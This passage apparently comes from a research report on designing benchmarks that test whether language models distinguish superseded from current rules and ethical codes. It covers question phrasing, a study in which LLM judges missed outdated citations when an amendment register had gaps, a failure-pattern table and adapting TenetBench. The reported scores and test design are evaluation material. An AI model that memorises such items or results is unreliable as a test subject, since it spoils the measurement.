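Moving the year from the end of the question to the beginning raised scores by 1% to 5%. More than half of the right answers stayed right when the year was removed, so many of the questions hardly tested knowledge of dates. Questions about rules that have since been reversed avoid this weakness, because the right answer differs between the two periods.

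For codes, a curator could write each question in four or five ways, some with "fifteen years ago" instead of a year, and average the results for each item. The extra phrasings make each item's score more reliable but do not add independent items to the 400.

### Whether model judges notice a superseded document

Free-form answers need a grader, which will usually be another language model when each tested model produces thousands of answers. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether such judges notice that an answer relies on a replaced document. They used 48 cases in which one technical standard for the internet had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified a topic on a certain date, and a prepared answer cited the old document for a date after its replacement.

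The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from an amendment record. Shah and colleagues removed half the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 superseded documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record lists the document as in force | The same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
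|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With a complete and correct record, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have caught them all. When the record had a gap, the judges mostly relied on it anyway and passed the answer without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help the judges catch the errors they now missed. The warning helped three of the judges catch them, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, again flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

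The study covers only four judges, 24 errors and one kind of document, and it uses only abstracts. In an earlier pilot with a different selection of gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 kept 10 of its 11 catches. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who grades answers against a register. If the register lacks an amendment, the judge is likely to accept the withdrawn rule, and the mistake will not show in the model's score.

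Shah and colleagues' controls transfer easily to codes. One control is an answer that cites the old document for a date when it still applied. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B rejected 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 citations that were correct for their date, so it was objecting to old documents in general. Another precaution is to make the judge give its reason. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current document, but never because the document was out of date.

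A curator can avoid much of this by using multiple-choice questions, which a program can score. For free-text answers, the judge model should receive the text of the version that applied, and the curator should sometimes swap in the other version to check that the verdict changes. People should also grade a sample. Clinicians reviewed 300 answers for Zeng and colleagues and found that 52.0% fully incorporated the new guidance, while GPT-5, as judge, counted 57.3% of the same answers. Anichkov and colleagues cite a study in which identical runs of one judge disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, so small differences between training runs may come from the grading.

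### Signs of failure

The pattern of errors across the four forms gives some idea of what went wrong. The remedies below are suggestions, since nobody has tested them on codes.

| Pattern | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the question has a date, but the old rule when it has none | The model can separate the versions but has the wrong default | Keep date prefixes on all superseded copies; put today's date in the prompt |
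| Right about today, but unable to state the old rule in any phrasing | Loss of history | Raise the minimum number of old copies |
| Right on dated recall questions, but the new rule in cases about old conduct | The model does not use the date of the events | Add dated cases to fine-tuning; tell the model to check the timing |
| A different rule for each period where none changed | Invented change | Add dated copies of unchanged provisions |
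| Right only when the question uses the training label | The model has learned the format but not the date | Vary the format in training |

If a model is asked what a rule was in 2007 and gives the current version, that answer alone does not show whether the model has lost the old version or failed to use the date. Asking what the rule was before its last amendment helps, because a model that can answer this has retained the old version. In Guan and colleagues' year-by-year test, GPT-5 accepted the newer advice and rejected the older advice for every year since 2000 on 12.7% of the recommendations. Either fault could produce this pattern.

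### The search for a direct test on ethical codes

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test that compares editions of a code of ethics, or to have compared how models trained with and without version labels answer such questions. A small study in a professional journal is easy to miss, so this absence is less certain than it would be for a large benchmark.

New tests based on ethical codes treat each code as fixed. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) presents MindEth-Bench, which tests whether models keep to professional ethics throughout Chinese mental-health conversations. Its five sources include the second edition of the Chinese Psychological Society's ethics code, from 2018, and a trial code for psychological services from June 2025. It omits the first edition of the society's code, although pairing the two editions would have been a natural way to add questions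 about past standards.

Anichkov and colleagues' TenetBench would probably be the easiest to adapt, because its software generates requests from the text of any code of conduct and could process two editions. For each request that conflicts with a clause, it already includes a harmless one set in the same situation. To compare editions, the two requests could be identical except for the date. For example, a memo that relies on Standard 1.02 to justify following the law would be consistent with the standard in 2007 but not in 2015.

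TenetBench identifies a clause by its position in the document, so matching clauses across editions would pair unrelated rules if the numbering had changed. The permanent names in the curator's register would have to replace these identifiers. The benchmark's method for handling copyrighted codes is useful as it stands. Anichkov and colleagues withhold the wording but release a digital fingerprint of each clause, which will not match if another team's copy comes from an edition with different text.
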